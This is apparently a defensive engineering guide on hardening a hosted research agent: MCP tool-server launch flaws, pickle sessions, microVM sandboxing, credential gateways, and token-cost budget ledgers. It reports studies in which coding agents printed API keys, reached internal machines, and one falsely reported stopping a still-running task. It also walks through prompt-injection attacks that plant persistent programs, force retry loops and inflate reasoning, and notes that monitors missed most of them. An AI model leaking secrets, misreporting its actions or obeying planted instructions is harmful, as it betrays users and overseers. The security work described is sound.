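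Even the 7,000 may include servers where a stranger can't change which program starts, because a server that launches one fixed program from a protected file also has stdio active. Counts of a single product also vary. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations through Shodan, while the security company Intruder reported more than 300 in its own scan.

The better evidence is that OX ran commands on six live platforms and described the same weakness in 14 named products. This shows that the mistake is common among applications that let users configure tool servers, but not how many installations an attacker could take over.

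### Is it a flaw in MCP?

Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change how MCP launches programs. VentureBeat reports that the company's only on-record response was "expected". OX says Anthropic described the launch method as a secure default and left developers to check input.

VentureBeat gives the technical case for that answer. Anyone who can edit the settings is by definition allowed to run programs on that machine. Stdio exists to start local programs of any kind, so a limit in the protocol would either break it or move the problem into the program it starts. A general standard also can't list in advance the programs each application will need.

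OX asked Anthropic to have developers list the permitted commands in advance, so that user input could only select from that list. Failing that, it wanted developers to set a flag to acknowledge that a launch could run anything. Changing the official libraries would protect the many projects that depend on them, while patching each application would not stop the next developer from making the same mistake. Carter Rees, an AI executive at Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure repeated across so many independent products is no longer just a developer's error.

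The argument from authorisation works for someone editing a file on a laptop, but not for LangFlow, where a visitor without an account could supply the setting. But the application has to check who may supply a command, because the library that starts the program receives only the command, with no information about who wrote it. OX got past both of the simple allowlists it tested, which counts against that approach. A list of complete commands, including their arguments, would be stronger. The flag is the easiest proposal to defend. A careless developer could still set it, but it would take little work to add and would warn someone who was about to connect a web form to a launch command. As with Ray, a safer default would prevent some mistakes, even if deployers remain responsible for the rest.

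### Changes to MCP since the report

VentureBeat reported that Anthropic added a caution about stdio to its security policy nine days after OX first contacted the company in January 2026. However, Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) dates the first warnings to November 2025. The researchers said the policy change "didn't fix anything".

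According to a summary of the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, from a copy stored in July, the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and operators who run tool servers with fewer privileges must enforce the separation themselves. The passage covers attacks between a client and a tool server, but doesn't specify who may choose the command to run.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the user the whole command, mark it as dangerous and wait for approval. The project had a proposal for this rule before OX published. The document also recommends running local tool servers in a sandbox. It describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable" but warns that a separate service that starts tool servers on request can let an attacker use a flaw in a web page to take control of the machine. The consent rule helps people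 who install tools on their own computers but does little to protect a hosted service, where the person clicking "approve" may be the attacker.

noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) reports that a new version of the protocol came out on 28 July, the first since Anthropic handed MCP to the Linux Foundation. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate highlights a design that no longer keeps sessions, closer alignment with common login standards, and a policy for retiring old features. None of these restricts what a client may launch. Further changes are possible, since the project's Security Interest Group lists the isolation of stdio processes among the subjects it shares with the transports group.

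### A setting that Flowise evaluated as code

An earlier flaw in Flowise, CVE-2025-59528, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Users entered the settings for an MCP server as text, and version 3.0.5 converted that text into a structured object by evaluating it as JavaScript. Any code in the text ran on the server while Flowise was still reading the setting, regardless of which programs Flowise allowed. Version 3.0.6 fixed the flaw.

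This is the same fault as a parser that evaluates a model's reply as code, except that the text comes from a user. An allowlist of programs would not have helped, because the code ran before Flowise had a program name to compare with the list. A review of settings therefore has to cover how the service reads them as well as what it does with them.

### Skills and plug-ins that run before the permission check

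A skill may contain only written instructions, but many also include scripts. A plug-in is usually a program, and its code can run before the agent checks permission for a tool call. A package manager may run a set-up script during installation. When Python loads a module, it runs every statement at the top level of the file, so merely listing a plug-in's tools can run its code. Some agents also run start-up commands found in a project folder.

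CVE-2025-59536 describes a case of the last kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, the program asks whether to trust it. Before version 1.0.111, a project could run code before the user answered.

The team can find such faults by writing down the order of events: download, install, load, list the tools, ask for permission, run. Anything before the permission step needs its own control. For example, a plug-in can describe its tools in a plain data file, so the service can list them without loading any code. The service can also install packages with set-up scripts turned off, though some packages won't work without them.

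### Saved files that run when a program opens them

To save a session, a program converts the objects in its memory into bytes (serialization), and it later rebuilds the objects from those bytes (deserialization). Some formats hold only data, such as text, numbers and lists. Python's pickle format can also hold instructions for rebuilding an object, which may call functions named in the file. Loading a malicious pickle file can therefore run code before the program is able to check the resulting object.

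Pickle is convenient for a command-line tool, and the risk is small while people open only their own files. The risk is much larger in a service, where a stranger might upload a session through an import feature, write to the database that holds it, or use a path traversal flaw to replace the file. Encrypting the files on disk doesn't help if the service will encrypt whatever the stranger uploads.

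Switching to JSON removes the problem only if the program treats the contents as data. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the state of a run in checkpoints. Before version 3.0, its checkpoint library could rebuild objects from descriptions in saved JSON, so loading a malicious checkpoint could run code (CVE-2025-64439).

### Flaws in the libraries underneath

A team can avoid all these mistakes in its own code and still get them from a library. OX found that LangChain's MCP adapters and the FastMCP library pass launch settings straight to the same underlying function. The team's planned automated search would miss that path because it covers only the team's own code.

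MCP's guidance describes another case. A tool server may send the client the address of a login page. If the client opens the address through a shell, a hostile server can include a command in it. That command would run on the team's machine, even though the team might think the client only connects to a remote service.

The team can find known flaws by keeping a list of every library and version in the service, including libraries that other libraries bring in, and having an automated check compare it with public advisories. For each match, the team should then determine whether an attacker can reach the faulty function. The research agent reads PDFs written by strangers, so a flaw in its PDF-reading software is urgent. Flaws in a library's test tools can usually wait if those tools aren't installed on the server.

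### Who may change what the service starts

The most useful control is to treat these settings as program code, so that changes to them go through code review and reach the service in a release instead of through a form. The arguments, environment variables and folders that the system searches for programs need the same protection as the program's name.

People who run an agent seldom need permission to decide which programs it can start. An ordinary user can choose a tool by a short identifier, and the server can look up the command in its own protected list, much as AutoGen Studio has done since its fix for AutoJack. If customers must bring their own tools, the service can connect to tool servers that they run on their own machines. The service then starts no programs for them, but it still has to check each server's address, for the same reason that the download tool has to check addresses.

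Some makers of agent software rejected OX's reports because their products run the command in a sandbox. OX accepts that this can protect other users' data, but an attacker can still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic. It is therefore still necessary to control who can start programs in a sandbox.

Pinning a plug-in means recording its exact version and a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file does. Pinning the launch command isn't enough, because many commands for starting tool servers download the newest version each time. A signature adds evidence of who published the file. Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the code is harmless, so someone still has to review the first version and each update. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity checks and supply-chain failures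 as separate threats. The distinction matters because a hash can detect a package that changed after review, but not one that was already malicious when the team chose it. Pinned packages also miss security fixes until somebody updates them, so the team needs to schedule regular updates.

### The research agent's tool servers

The team had already decided to make the settings file read-only and to reject launch commands in requests. It now moves the file into the code repository, where the release maintainer must approve changes. Each entry will contain an identifier, the full path of one program, fixed arguments and the few environment variables the program needs. The server will read the file as JSON, reject unknown fields, and refuse to start if an entry doesn't match the approved list.

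Neither tool server will download anything at launch. The build process will install both at pinned versions and check their hashes against the recorded ones. The team will review the code that each server runs when it is installed and loaded. The servers will run without the keys to the model provider.

One of the two servers also has an administration feature that can add more tool servers. The team wouldn't expose the feature to users, but the model could call it like any other tool. The team removes the feature from the installed copy, because only hiding it from the tool list would repeat the mistake in DocsGPT and Letta.

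### The research agent's saved sessions

The command-line version saves sessions with pickle. If the service also used pickle, a user who could alter a session might run code when a worker opened it. Each session also includes a copy of the settings, so that a user can repeat an old run exactly. Even with a safe format, resuming a session could restore an old or altered launch command from that copy and bypass the protected settings file.

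The new format will be JSON with fixed fields for the owner, question, messages, sources and task progress. It won't contain class names, program paths or launch commands. The session may record a tool's identifier, but the worker will look it up in the current list, so a saved session can't restore a tool the team has withdrawn. The session store will check sizes and types before a worker uses any of the data, and the worker will still treat the messages as untrusted text.

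Existing users will want to keep their pickle files. The team will supply a converter that runs on the user's own computer, with a warning to convert only files that the user created. The service will refuse the old format. Converting files automatically on upload would be more convenient, but the service would have to open them first, which could run code hidden in them.

The team can write the tests now. The first tests will try to start the service with an unapproved program, with an extra argument, and with a package whose hash has changed. Each attempt must fail before anything launches. Another test will give the session store a harmless pickle file that creates a marker file if loaded. That test passes if the store rejects the session and the marker doesn't appear. The last test will run inside the code-running tool and try to change the settings file and the folders that hold the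 two tool servers.

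## Choose how to contain code that will run

The research agent's code-running tool will execute programs that a model writes after reading strangers' web pages. Checks on logins, arguments and settings won't stop every hostile program, so the team assumes one will run and asks what it could read or change, which machines it could reach, and what it could leave behind.

In the command-line version, a hostile program has the same access as its user, and it can leave another program running after the agent exits.

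### What separates the code from the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from it. The middle options below differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

| Where the code runs | What separates it from the host | What a hostile program can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own process | Nothing | Everything in the worker's memory, including keys |
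| A separate operating-system user | File permissions | Files open to every account, the network, and flaws in the host's kernel |
| A container | The host's kernel, which gives the code its own view of files, processes and network | Flaws in the host's kernel, and anything the operator shares with the container |
| A container with a user-space kernel | An ordinary program that answers most system calls itself | Flaws in that program, and the calls it passes to the host |
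| A lightweight virtual machine (microVM) | The processor's virtualization features and a separate kernel | Flaws in the software that runs the virtual machine |
| A separate machine | Separate hardware | Whatever the network lets it reach |

Linux can restrict a program without a container. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that limits which folders each command can use and which addresses it can contact. The tool needs no administrator rights, so it suits a developer's laptop. But it relies on the host's kernel being secure, and Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM for a service whose users may attack one another.

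A container also depends on the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one Linux machine. Code in the container product ran on the host's kernel, so it could try to exploit any unpatched kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger.

Google's gVisor is the best-known user-space kernel. In the comparison, a filter restricted it to 84 of the host's system calls, while E2B, which uses the microVM software Firecracker, was limited to 55. The researchers also checked 14 kernel features associated with past attacks. Programs could reach 5 of them in gVisor, 7 in E2B and 11 in the container. They could reach 11 and 12 in two other microVM products, so microVMs can differ a great deal. These counts are only a rough guide, because a program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and code in a microVM normally reaches the virtual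 machine's own kernel before the host's.

Update speed varied even more. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready when a flaw became public. Some products were up to date, but one had gone at least 471 days without adopting a newer version. A team should check a product's update record before choosing it. The study excluded attacks by one customer on another, so it can't show which product is safest for a public service.

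Sandboxes have been breached in practice, and OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* cites a 2026 case involving AI agents under test.

### What a sandbox costs

Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on a workstation. It took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and roughly a quarter of a second in Docker, about 44 times as long. They also list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but they didn't measure either. The Firecracker figure is plausible. AWS, which created Firecracker, gave a start-up time below 125 milliseconds at launch. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that runs each job in its own Firecracker microVM, puts start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

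However, *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) says that Kata Containers, which run each container inside a virtual machine, start more slowly than Docker. The figures probably conflict because some cover only the virtual machine and others include the container inside it.

For a tool that runs Python, loading packages can take much longer than setting up the isolation. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the startup time of a container whose image included three large packages. With nothing already stored on the machine, the container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. The paper also reports that restoring a snapshot (a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory) with one package already loaded took between 0.29 and 0.42 seconds.

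The research agent's tasks average 4 minutes. If every task waited 17.4 seconds for a sandbox, the service would finish about 699 tasks an hour instead of 750. If sandboxes started from a snapshot, it would finish only one or two fewer than 750, so start-up time is a weak reason to choose a less secure sandbox.

Some sandboxes also slow the code while it runs. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no penalty for calculations that mainly use the processor, because the code runs directly on it. gVisor's *Production guide* warns that programs that use files or the network heavily will run more slowly. In a gVisor (2021) post, engineers at the financial-technology company Ant reported overhead below 1% for 70% of their applications and below 3% for another 25%. They had tuned gVisor for their own workloads, so other users may see larger slowdowns.

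Firecracker adds less than 5 MB of memory per container beyond what the virtual machine itself uses, according to its design paper, *Firecracker*. Separate kernels can also reduce interference between jobs. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) tested one job alongside up to seven memory-intensive ones. The other jobs slowed it down in an ordinary container, but not in a Firecracker microVM after startup.

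### Keep credentials outside

The code-running sandbox should contain no keys. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that, under each one, a process could read the environment variables of another process running under the same account. Developers often keep API keys in these variables. When the researchers asked for such a key, Codex CLI printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code in four of five. Gemini CLI masked it every time, but only the model's own behavior kept the key from being printed.

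It is difficult to hide keys from a program running on the same machine. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) explains that hiding every file with a secret-sounding name breaks projects that need those files, while hiding only the standard login folders leaves other secrets readable.

If the code needs to call an outside service, a gateway can hold the key. In Tracekit Box, the virtual machine contains only a placeholder, which the program includes in its request. A proxy on the host checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key, and removes the key from any reply that contains it. *Airlock* (2026) similarly adds a key only to requests that meet the user's policy for the destination. *Aegis OS* (2026) also gives each sandbox a random token for reaching its proxy, so one agent can't use another's permissions.

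A hostile program can still make calls through the gateway that the policy allows. For example, if the key permits deletion, the program may be able to delete data without having access to the key. The gateway should therefore limit the operations as well as the destination, and the key should have few permissions.

### Limit outbound connections

OWASP recommends blocking all outbound connections by default and allowing only those the task needs. This limit should cover the whole sandbox. In Li and colleagues' tests, the web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked for internal addresses, but a shell command could reach an internal machine in those two agents and in Codex CLI. When a real model chose the commands, Codex CLI reached that machine in five of five runs and Gemini CLI in one of five, while Claude Code's model never attempted to reach it.

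A list of permitted network addresses may still allow too much, because a permitted address can also lead to an endpoint that an attacker controls. Sandlock can also check the host name, request type and path. It looks up each permitted host name once at the start and keeps the result, which prevents DNS rebinding. It can inspect encrypted requests only if the program trusts a certificate that the sandbox supplies.

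Internal services need the same scrutiny as the public internet. Two sandboxes with no direct connection can exchange data through a cache, a package store or a queue that both can write to. OWASP advises that jobs that only download packages should not have permission to publish them. It also warns that network limits can't stop a program from sending data out through a service it is allowed to use.

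### Destroy the environment after use

A sandbox that protects the host can still fail to protect the user. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities* (2025), published by the security company Trend Micro, Park examined the ChatGPT feature that analyses uploaded files. The feature ran code in a container that stayed active for the whole session, which could last several hours.

Park showed that hidden instructions could lead the assistant to start a program that kept running in the background. The program could then alter documents that the user uploaded later in the same session, for example by changing their links. It could do this without leaving the container because the user's files were already inside. The service stopped the program by resetting the container when the session ended, but by then the user might have downloaded an altered document and sent it to colleagues.

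The study covers one product and reports no victims, but any sandbox that runs code and later receives new files has the same weakness. Park recommends restricting background programs, file access and internet connections. He also recommends checking data that leaves the sandbox, after finding that a malformed spreadsheet could cause an error in the sandbox that spread to the rest of the service.

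A shorter-lived sandbox gives a hostile program fewer files to alter. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run each task in its own cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files. Readie discards its container after every request. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a system, DeltaBox, that returns a sandbox to an earlier state in a few milliseconds.

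Destroying the whole sandbox is safer than asking the agent to stop its own programs. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task while the process was still running. However, OWASP points out that destroying the sandbox doesn't undo changes the program made to outside services or invalidate stolen credentials.

### How far the comparison with operating systems goes

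*Ring-0 by Default* (Li et al.) attributes these weaknesses to a common cause. An agent does the work of an operating system, because it shares files and processes among several activities, controls access to them through tool calls, and keeps information between sessions. Operating system designers assumed that a running program might be hostile, and they built protections over decades. Agent developers treated the model as cooperative, so agents took on these functions without most of the protections.

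The researchers judge protections by a standard from 1972. Every access must go through a check, the program being controlled must be unable to alter the check, and the check must be simple enough to verify. A rule in the prompt fails all three requirements, partly because a downloaded page in the same prompt can override it. A sandbox around the agent meets them, but it doesn't separate the user's request from the downloaded page inside the agent, so both can lead to the same tool calls with the same authority.

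The comparison is useful because it points to existing solutions, such as separate accounts, resource limits and logs that a program can't edit. Li and colleagues identify five problems for which they found no ready-made solution. The agent writes its own log, trusts saved sessions, has no reliable clock, receives errors as text that may influence it, and uses tokens, which cost money.

Some of these problems are easier to solve in a service, where the server can keep the log, protect saved sessions and supply the time. The source of the time matters because, in tests, the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs, while a false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs. The cost problem is not entirely new, since cloud customers have long had to control metered bills.

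The comparison with an operating system does not hold for the influence of text. An operating system can copy a hostile document without following the instructions in it, but a model has to read the document to summarise it and may then act on what it reads. No account or memory boundary keeps the model from treating the text it is summarising as instructions.

The count of 65 missing protections also overstates the problem for a hosted service. Li and colleagues count only the protections that the agent itself provides, so a memory limit on the virtual machine running it doesn't change their result. For the research agent, a memory limit works equally well whether the team enforces it in the agent or on the virtual machine. But a virtual machine can't distinguish a permitted tool call that serves the user from one that serves the author of a web page.

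### The research agent's containment

The team chooses Firecracker microVMs for the code-running tool because programs for different users will run side by side on one machine, and separate kernels make it harder for one program to reach another. gVisor would also perform well because calculations mostly use the processor, and the team will use it if its hosting company doesn't support hardware virtualization. A separate machine for every job would isolate jobs better but cost too much. Another ChatGPT feature ran calculations in the user's browser when Park examined it, but the team rejects this approach because a queued job may run after the user has closed the page.

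Each program will get a new microVM, even within one job. Otherwise, a program influenced by one web page could alter files from the next page. The worker will copy in only the files that the program needs, collect a results file of limited size, and then destroy the microVM. If a later program needs those results, the worker will pass them in as data. The microVM will have no keys or network connection, and limited memory, disk and processor time.

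Without a network connection, programs can't install missing packages. Sivaraman and colleagues found that in 30.8% of 6,833 agent sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. So the team will include a broad set of statistical packages in the image and take a snapshot before any user data enters it. If restoring a snapshot takes 0.42 seconds, doing so for each of ten programs will add about 4 seconds to a task. Sivaraman and colleagues measured container snapshots, so the team will time restores on its own microVMs.

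The software that extracts text from PDFs will run in the same kind of microVM, with a new one for each document. The download tool needs the public web, so it will run in a container with no access to saved sessions, behind a proxy that blocks requests to internal addresses. Each tool server will have its own container. The workers will send model requests through a gateway that holds the provider's key.

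The team can write the containment tests now. A harmless program inside a microVM will try to read a marker file on the host, open a connection, find a file left by the previous program, and keep running after the worker has finished with it, and every attempt must fail.

A flaw in Firecracker or the host's kernel could still let a program escape its microVM and read other users' jobs and sessions. The team will install security updates promptly and keep the session store on a separate machine, so that an escape doesn't immediately expose every saved session.

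Private text could also leak without an escape. The code-running tool and the download tool can't contact each other, but the model passes information between them. If a hostile page influences the model, the model could put private text into a web address, and the download tool would send that text to the site's owner. The proxy could accept only addresses that came from the user or a search result, but then the agent couldn't follow links to other sources. The team decides to keep link-following in the first version and tell users not to submit confidential material.

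## Count the tokens and money a request can spend

The research agent's microVMs limit the resources a hostile program can use, but not the team's spending on model calls, which happen outside the microVMs. A web page can make a task expensive without running any program, by giving the agent more text to read or a reason to keep trying. Every model request passes through the gateway that holds the provider's key, so the team can limit spending there.

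### Why cost grows faster than the number of calls

Each model call re-sends the whole conversation. Suppose the first prompt has s tokens and each call adds r more, counting both the model's reply and the tool's result. The first call reads s tokens, the second reads s + r, the third reads s + 2r, and so on. The total for N calls is:

N·s + r·N(N − 1)/2 input tokens

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with its square. If s is 5,000 and r is 2,000, 10 calls read 140,000 tokens and 100 calls read 10.4 million, about 74 times as many.

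In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) attacked their own installation of OpenClaw and priced the results at July 2026 list rates. The prices below follow from their token counts and costs.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Input cost of 10 calls | Input cost of 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 and $15 | $0.42 | $31.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 and $10 | $0.18 | $13.00 |
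| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 and $0.28 | $0.02 | $1.46 |

The model's replies add little in this example. At 500 tokens each, 100 replies would cost another 75 cents on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The square term can't dominate forever, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The 100th call here would read 203,000 tokens. An agent that reaches its model's limit must either stop or replace older messages with a summary. If it summarises, the total grows more slowly from then on, but each call may still read a long prompt.

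### What caching changes

A provider can store the part of a prompt that it has already processed and charge less when the next call repeats it. In the 100-call example, only 203,000 of the 10.4 million tokens are new. If the provider charged a tenth of the usual price for the repeated tokens, the input would cost about $3.67 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of $31.20. The 10-call task would cost about 10 cents, so the 100-call task would still cost 35 times as much.

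The one-tenth price is an assumption. Discounts vary, and some providers may charge extra for storing text. An agent can also lose the discount by waiting too long between calls or changing an early part of the prompt.

Caching doesn't always reduce an attacker's advantage. That advantage is usually measured by the amplification factor, which is the resources a task uses under attack divided by the resources it normally uses. In Dong and Lu's most demanding test, Claude's input rose to 5.1 times its normal level, and about 95% of it was cached. If cached text were billed at a tenth of the normal input price, the input cost would rise to only 3.1 times its normal level. Gemini's input rose to 16.4 times its normal level, and its cost would rise by the same factor, because about 91% of its input was cached with or without the attack.

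### How an outsider raises the cost

The simplest way to raise r is to return a very long tool result. If a tool returns 100,000 tokens after the first of 10 calls, each of the other nine calls includes them as input. That adds 900,000 input tokens, or $2.70 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to a task that normally costs 42 cents. The same result would cost much less near the end of the task because fewer calls would repeat it.

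An outsider can also raise s. OpenClaw adds the instructions of every enabled skill to each prompt, so a long skill uses tokens even in tasks that never need it.

Misleading error messages raise N. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, asked coding agents to repair a failing test that depended on a service the researchers controlled. The service's error messages led the agents to keep retrying. When the researchers raised the number of retries from 50 to 100, token use grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.4 across five models. This fits the formula, in which doubling N multiplies the total by between two and about four, depending on which term is larger.

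A malicious tool can raise both N and the length of the model's output while the agent still gives the user a correct answer. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text that MCP tool servers show to an agent so that it called the same tool repeatedly, with very long arguments, before receiving the genuine result. They tested six models on 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). On ToolBench, the attack succeeded and Llama 3.3 still completed the task in 96.2% of cases, compared with a 98.1% completion rate without the attack. A check of the final answer would therefore miss most of these attacks.

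Dong and Lu put a similar attack into an OpenClaw skill and tested it with three commercial models. Some models wrote short programs to produce the long arguments, which kept their output small. But the repeated calls still made the models process the conversation again, so input accounted for most of the cost. One Claude test used the most tokens and would have cost the user about a dollar without returning a correct result.

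Long reasoning increases the output of a single call and can also lengthen later ones. In Li, Mu and colleagues' *OTora* (2026), an agent opened a page that led it to reason about difficult problems unrelated to its task. The page kept influencing the conversation, so the agent also reasoned at length in later turns. In tests on shopping, email and operating-system agents, visible reasoning grew to between 5 and 11 times its normal length, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

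These slowdowns apply only after the agent has opened the page. The researchers got the agent to open it in 39% to 58% of attempts with only ordinary access to a model's interface, and in at least 89% with full access to the model's internal calculations. Two of the models in the study, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are old, so the rates may not carry over to current ones.

A user can cause long output without hidden instructions. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary-looking requests for impractical, pointless work could make many models write far too much. The research agent's login would not stop this, because the person asking may have a genuine account.

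Some agents use a guardrail, a second model that reviews each proposed action. The guardrail reads much of the same untrusted text as the agent, and this text can also make the guardrail reason for too long. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased guardrails' token use by 13 to 63 times across eight models. When several agents shared a guardrail, one hostile document could delay all of them. More capable guardrail models sometimes reasoned for even longer.

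### What the amplification factors mean

The studies measured different things, so their factors can't rank the attacks. The table gives one of the largest increases from each.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Normal | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Output tokens per query, Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| *Clawdrain* | Input tokens per request, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 |
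| *OTora* | Time per task, email agent on GPT-OSS-120B | 28 seconds | 320 seconds | 11.4 |
| *From Shield to Target* | Delay in a system of several agents | Ratio only | Ratio only | 148 |
| *CARI* | Tokens per task with 100 retries, Codestral | 9,500 | 45 million | 4,755 |

The 658-fold figure is correct as a ratio of output tokens. The study's abstract calls it an increase in "per-query cost", and a later paper on defences repeats that description, but nobody measured a bill 658 times higher. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's output price, 57,255 tokens would cost about 86 cents. The factor is large partly because the normal answer was so short. Seed-32B had the smallest factor in the same study, 65.5, yet it produced 85,037 tokens per query under attack, far more than Mistral Large. A team setting a budget should therefore look at the number of tokens or dollars before the factor.

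The setting also affects the result. *Beyond Max Tokens* used a simulator with prepared tool results and tasks that needed only one tool. Dong and Lu used a complete agent whose normal requests already read thousands of tokens of instructions, so the same number of added tokens is a smaller multiple of normal use. Their cost figures are upper bounds because they priced cached text at the full rate.

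The CARI figures come only from successful attacks on an agent with no step limit. The attack succeeded in about 85% of trials across the five models. With default settings, it succeeded in 46.7% of trials on Codex and 80% on Claude Code, both commercial products, but the researchers didn't report token use for those trials. The factor of 4,755 depends on their choice of 100 retries, so it is neither a typical result nor a maximum.

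All five studies took place in laboratories or on the researchers' own installations, and none documents an attack on somebody else's service. The evidence for accidents is better. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents in real use overran their budgets, drawn from public issue reports for 21 frameworks. The cases include failures such as retry loops, and there is no evidence in the collection that attackers caused them. Because Khan looked for overruns, the collection can't show how often they happen, but it does show that a service needs spending limits even if nobody attacks it.

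### What simple limits can stop

An output cap limits how much the model can write in one call. *Beyond Max Tokens* applied a cap of 16,384 tokens per call, but average output still exceeded 57,000 tokens per query because each task made several calls. According to Khan, providers of several model families also bill for hidden reasoning even when it exceeds the output limit. Rules differ between providers, so a team should compare its usage records with the limits it sets.

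A step limit caps N. With the example's values, a limit of 20 calls would hold the input to 480,000 tokens, or $1.44 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the formula assumes that each call adds only 2,000 tokens, so the size of tool results needs a limit too. *Beyond Max Tokens* reports that under limits on tokens or tool calls, the attack still worked on most models and used as much of the allowance as it could. The limits kept the cost down but did not detect the attack.

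A per-user budget caps the total spending of many small tasks that each stay within their own limits. It works only if the service can identify its users and one person can't easily open many accounts. The budget must also hold when several workers spend from it at once. If two workers check the balance before either records its spending, both may spend the same money. In Khan's test, a program that didn't guard against this exceeded its budget in all 30 runs, while a Python counter that locked the balance during each update never did. Khan also built a Rust library that rejects the unguarded version before it runs. For a single agent, four lines of Python kept to the budget just as well.

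Loop detection stops an agent that repeats itself without making progress. It works for retry loops but can miss an agent that wastes money on calls that all differ. It can also stop legitimate work, such as repeatedly checking whether a slow calculation has finished. *Beyond Max Tokens* tested monitors that looked for unsafe or suspicious behavior rather than loops. These monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks because each step looked like a normal part of using the tool.

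Fu and colleagues also added a one-sentence rule against prescribed retry loops to the prompt. It stopped every retry attack on two models and didn't block the harmless tasks used for comparison. But the researchers knew the attack when they wrote the rule, and the model has to apply it while reading hostile text, so the gateway still needs its own limit.

### How a ledger reserves and settles tokens

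Many budget tools add up spending after each call, so the last call can take a task over its limit. With 50 workers, 50 calls could exceed it at once. A ledger avoids this by reserving the most a call could cost before the call is sent.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, published a detailed design for such a ledger. A trusted program that the agent can't change divides each task into fixed subtasks. It gives each subtask an allowance once, based on earlier harmless runs and the size of the first request. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't produce another allowance. The gateway then handles every model call in four steps:

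1. Reserve. The gateway counts the tokens in the complete prompt, adds the longest permitted reply, and sets that amount aside. If the allowance is too small, it doesn't send the call.
2. Dispatch. The gateway records that it is sending the call and then sends it. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the provider did the work, the reservation stays in place and the gateway doesn't blindly send the call again.
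3. Settle. The gateway records what the call really used, even if the result was an error, and returns the unused part of the reservation.
4. Release. The gateway checks the result and any effects on other systems before it passes the result to the agent.

Suppose a task may use 1,000,000 tokens. The program keeps 100,000 for recovery and gives the first subtask 300,000. A call with a 40,000-token prompt and a 4,000-token reply limit reserves 44,000. If it uses 41,000, the gateway returns 3,000 and the subtask has 259,000 left. Tokens spent, reserved, held by subtasks, not yet assigned and kept for recovery must always add up to 1,000,000. After this call, 41,000 are spent, none are reserved, 259,000 are held by the subtask, 600,000 are unassigned and 100,000 are kept for recovery.

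The gateway can refuse a subtask's call before the subtask has spent its whole allowance. If the subtask has 43,000 tokens left, the gateway will refuse the same call because its reservation is larger than that, even though the call would have used only 41,000. An allowance based only on past spending would therefore be too small, so Chen and colleagues also allow for the largest reservation that a subtask needs at any point.

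The recovery pool holds tokens for continuing interrupted tasks. When a subtask runs out of tokens, appears to be looping or hits a temporary fault, its ordinary spending stops. The trusted program may then rebuild the prompt from information it has checked and continue the subtask with tokens from the pool. All subtasks share the pool and a fixed number of attempts, and nothing refills either one. If each failure brought a new allowance, an attacker could keep a task running by making it fail repeatedly.

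*Agent libOS* (2026) describes another system that reserves budget before spending it. The system charges each operation to the process that performed it and to every process above it, so an agent can't exceed its budget by starting helpers. If the system can't determine what an interrupted call used, it charges the maximum. The paper also notes that if the accounting fails after an action in an outside service, the budget can't undo that action.

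### What the ledger achieved

Chen and colleagues tested their design on customer-service tasks and other tool-based work. They compared it with an agent that followed the same subtasks under the same step limit and deadline, but without the ledger, the recovery pool or their other additions. Without an attack, average token use changed by less than 2% with both models. The success rate stayed at 76% with Qwen3.8-Flash and rose from 83% to 86% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table gives the results for Qwen under the strongest form of each attack.

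| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | With the defence | Task success without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless text added to up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 percentage points lower with the defence |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

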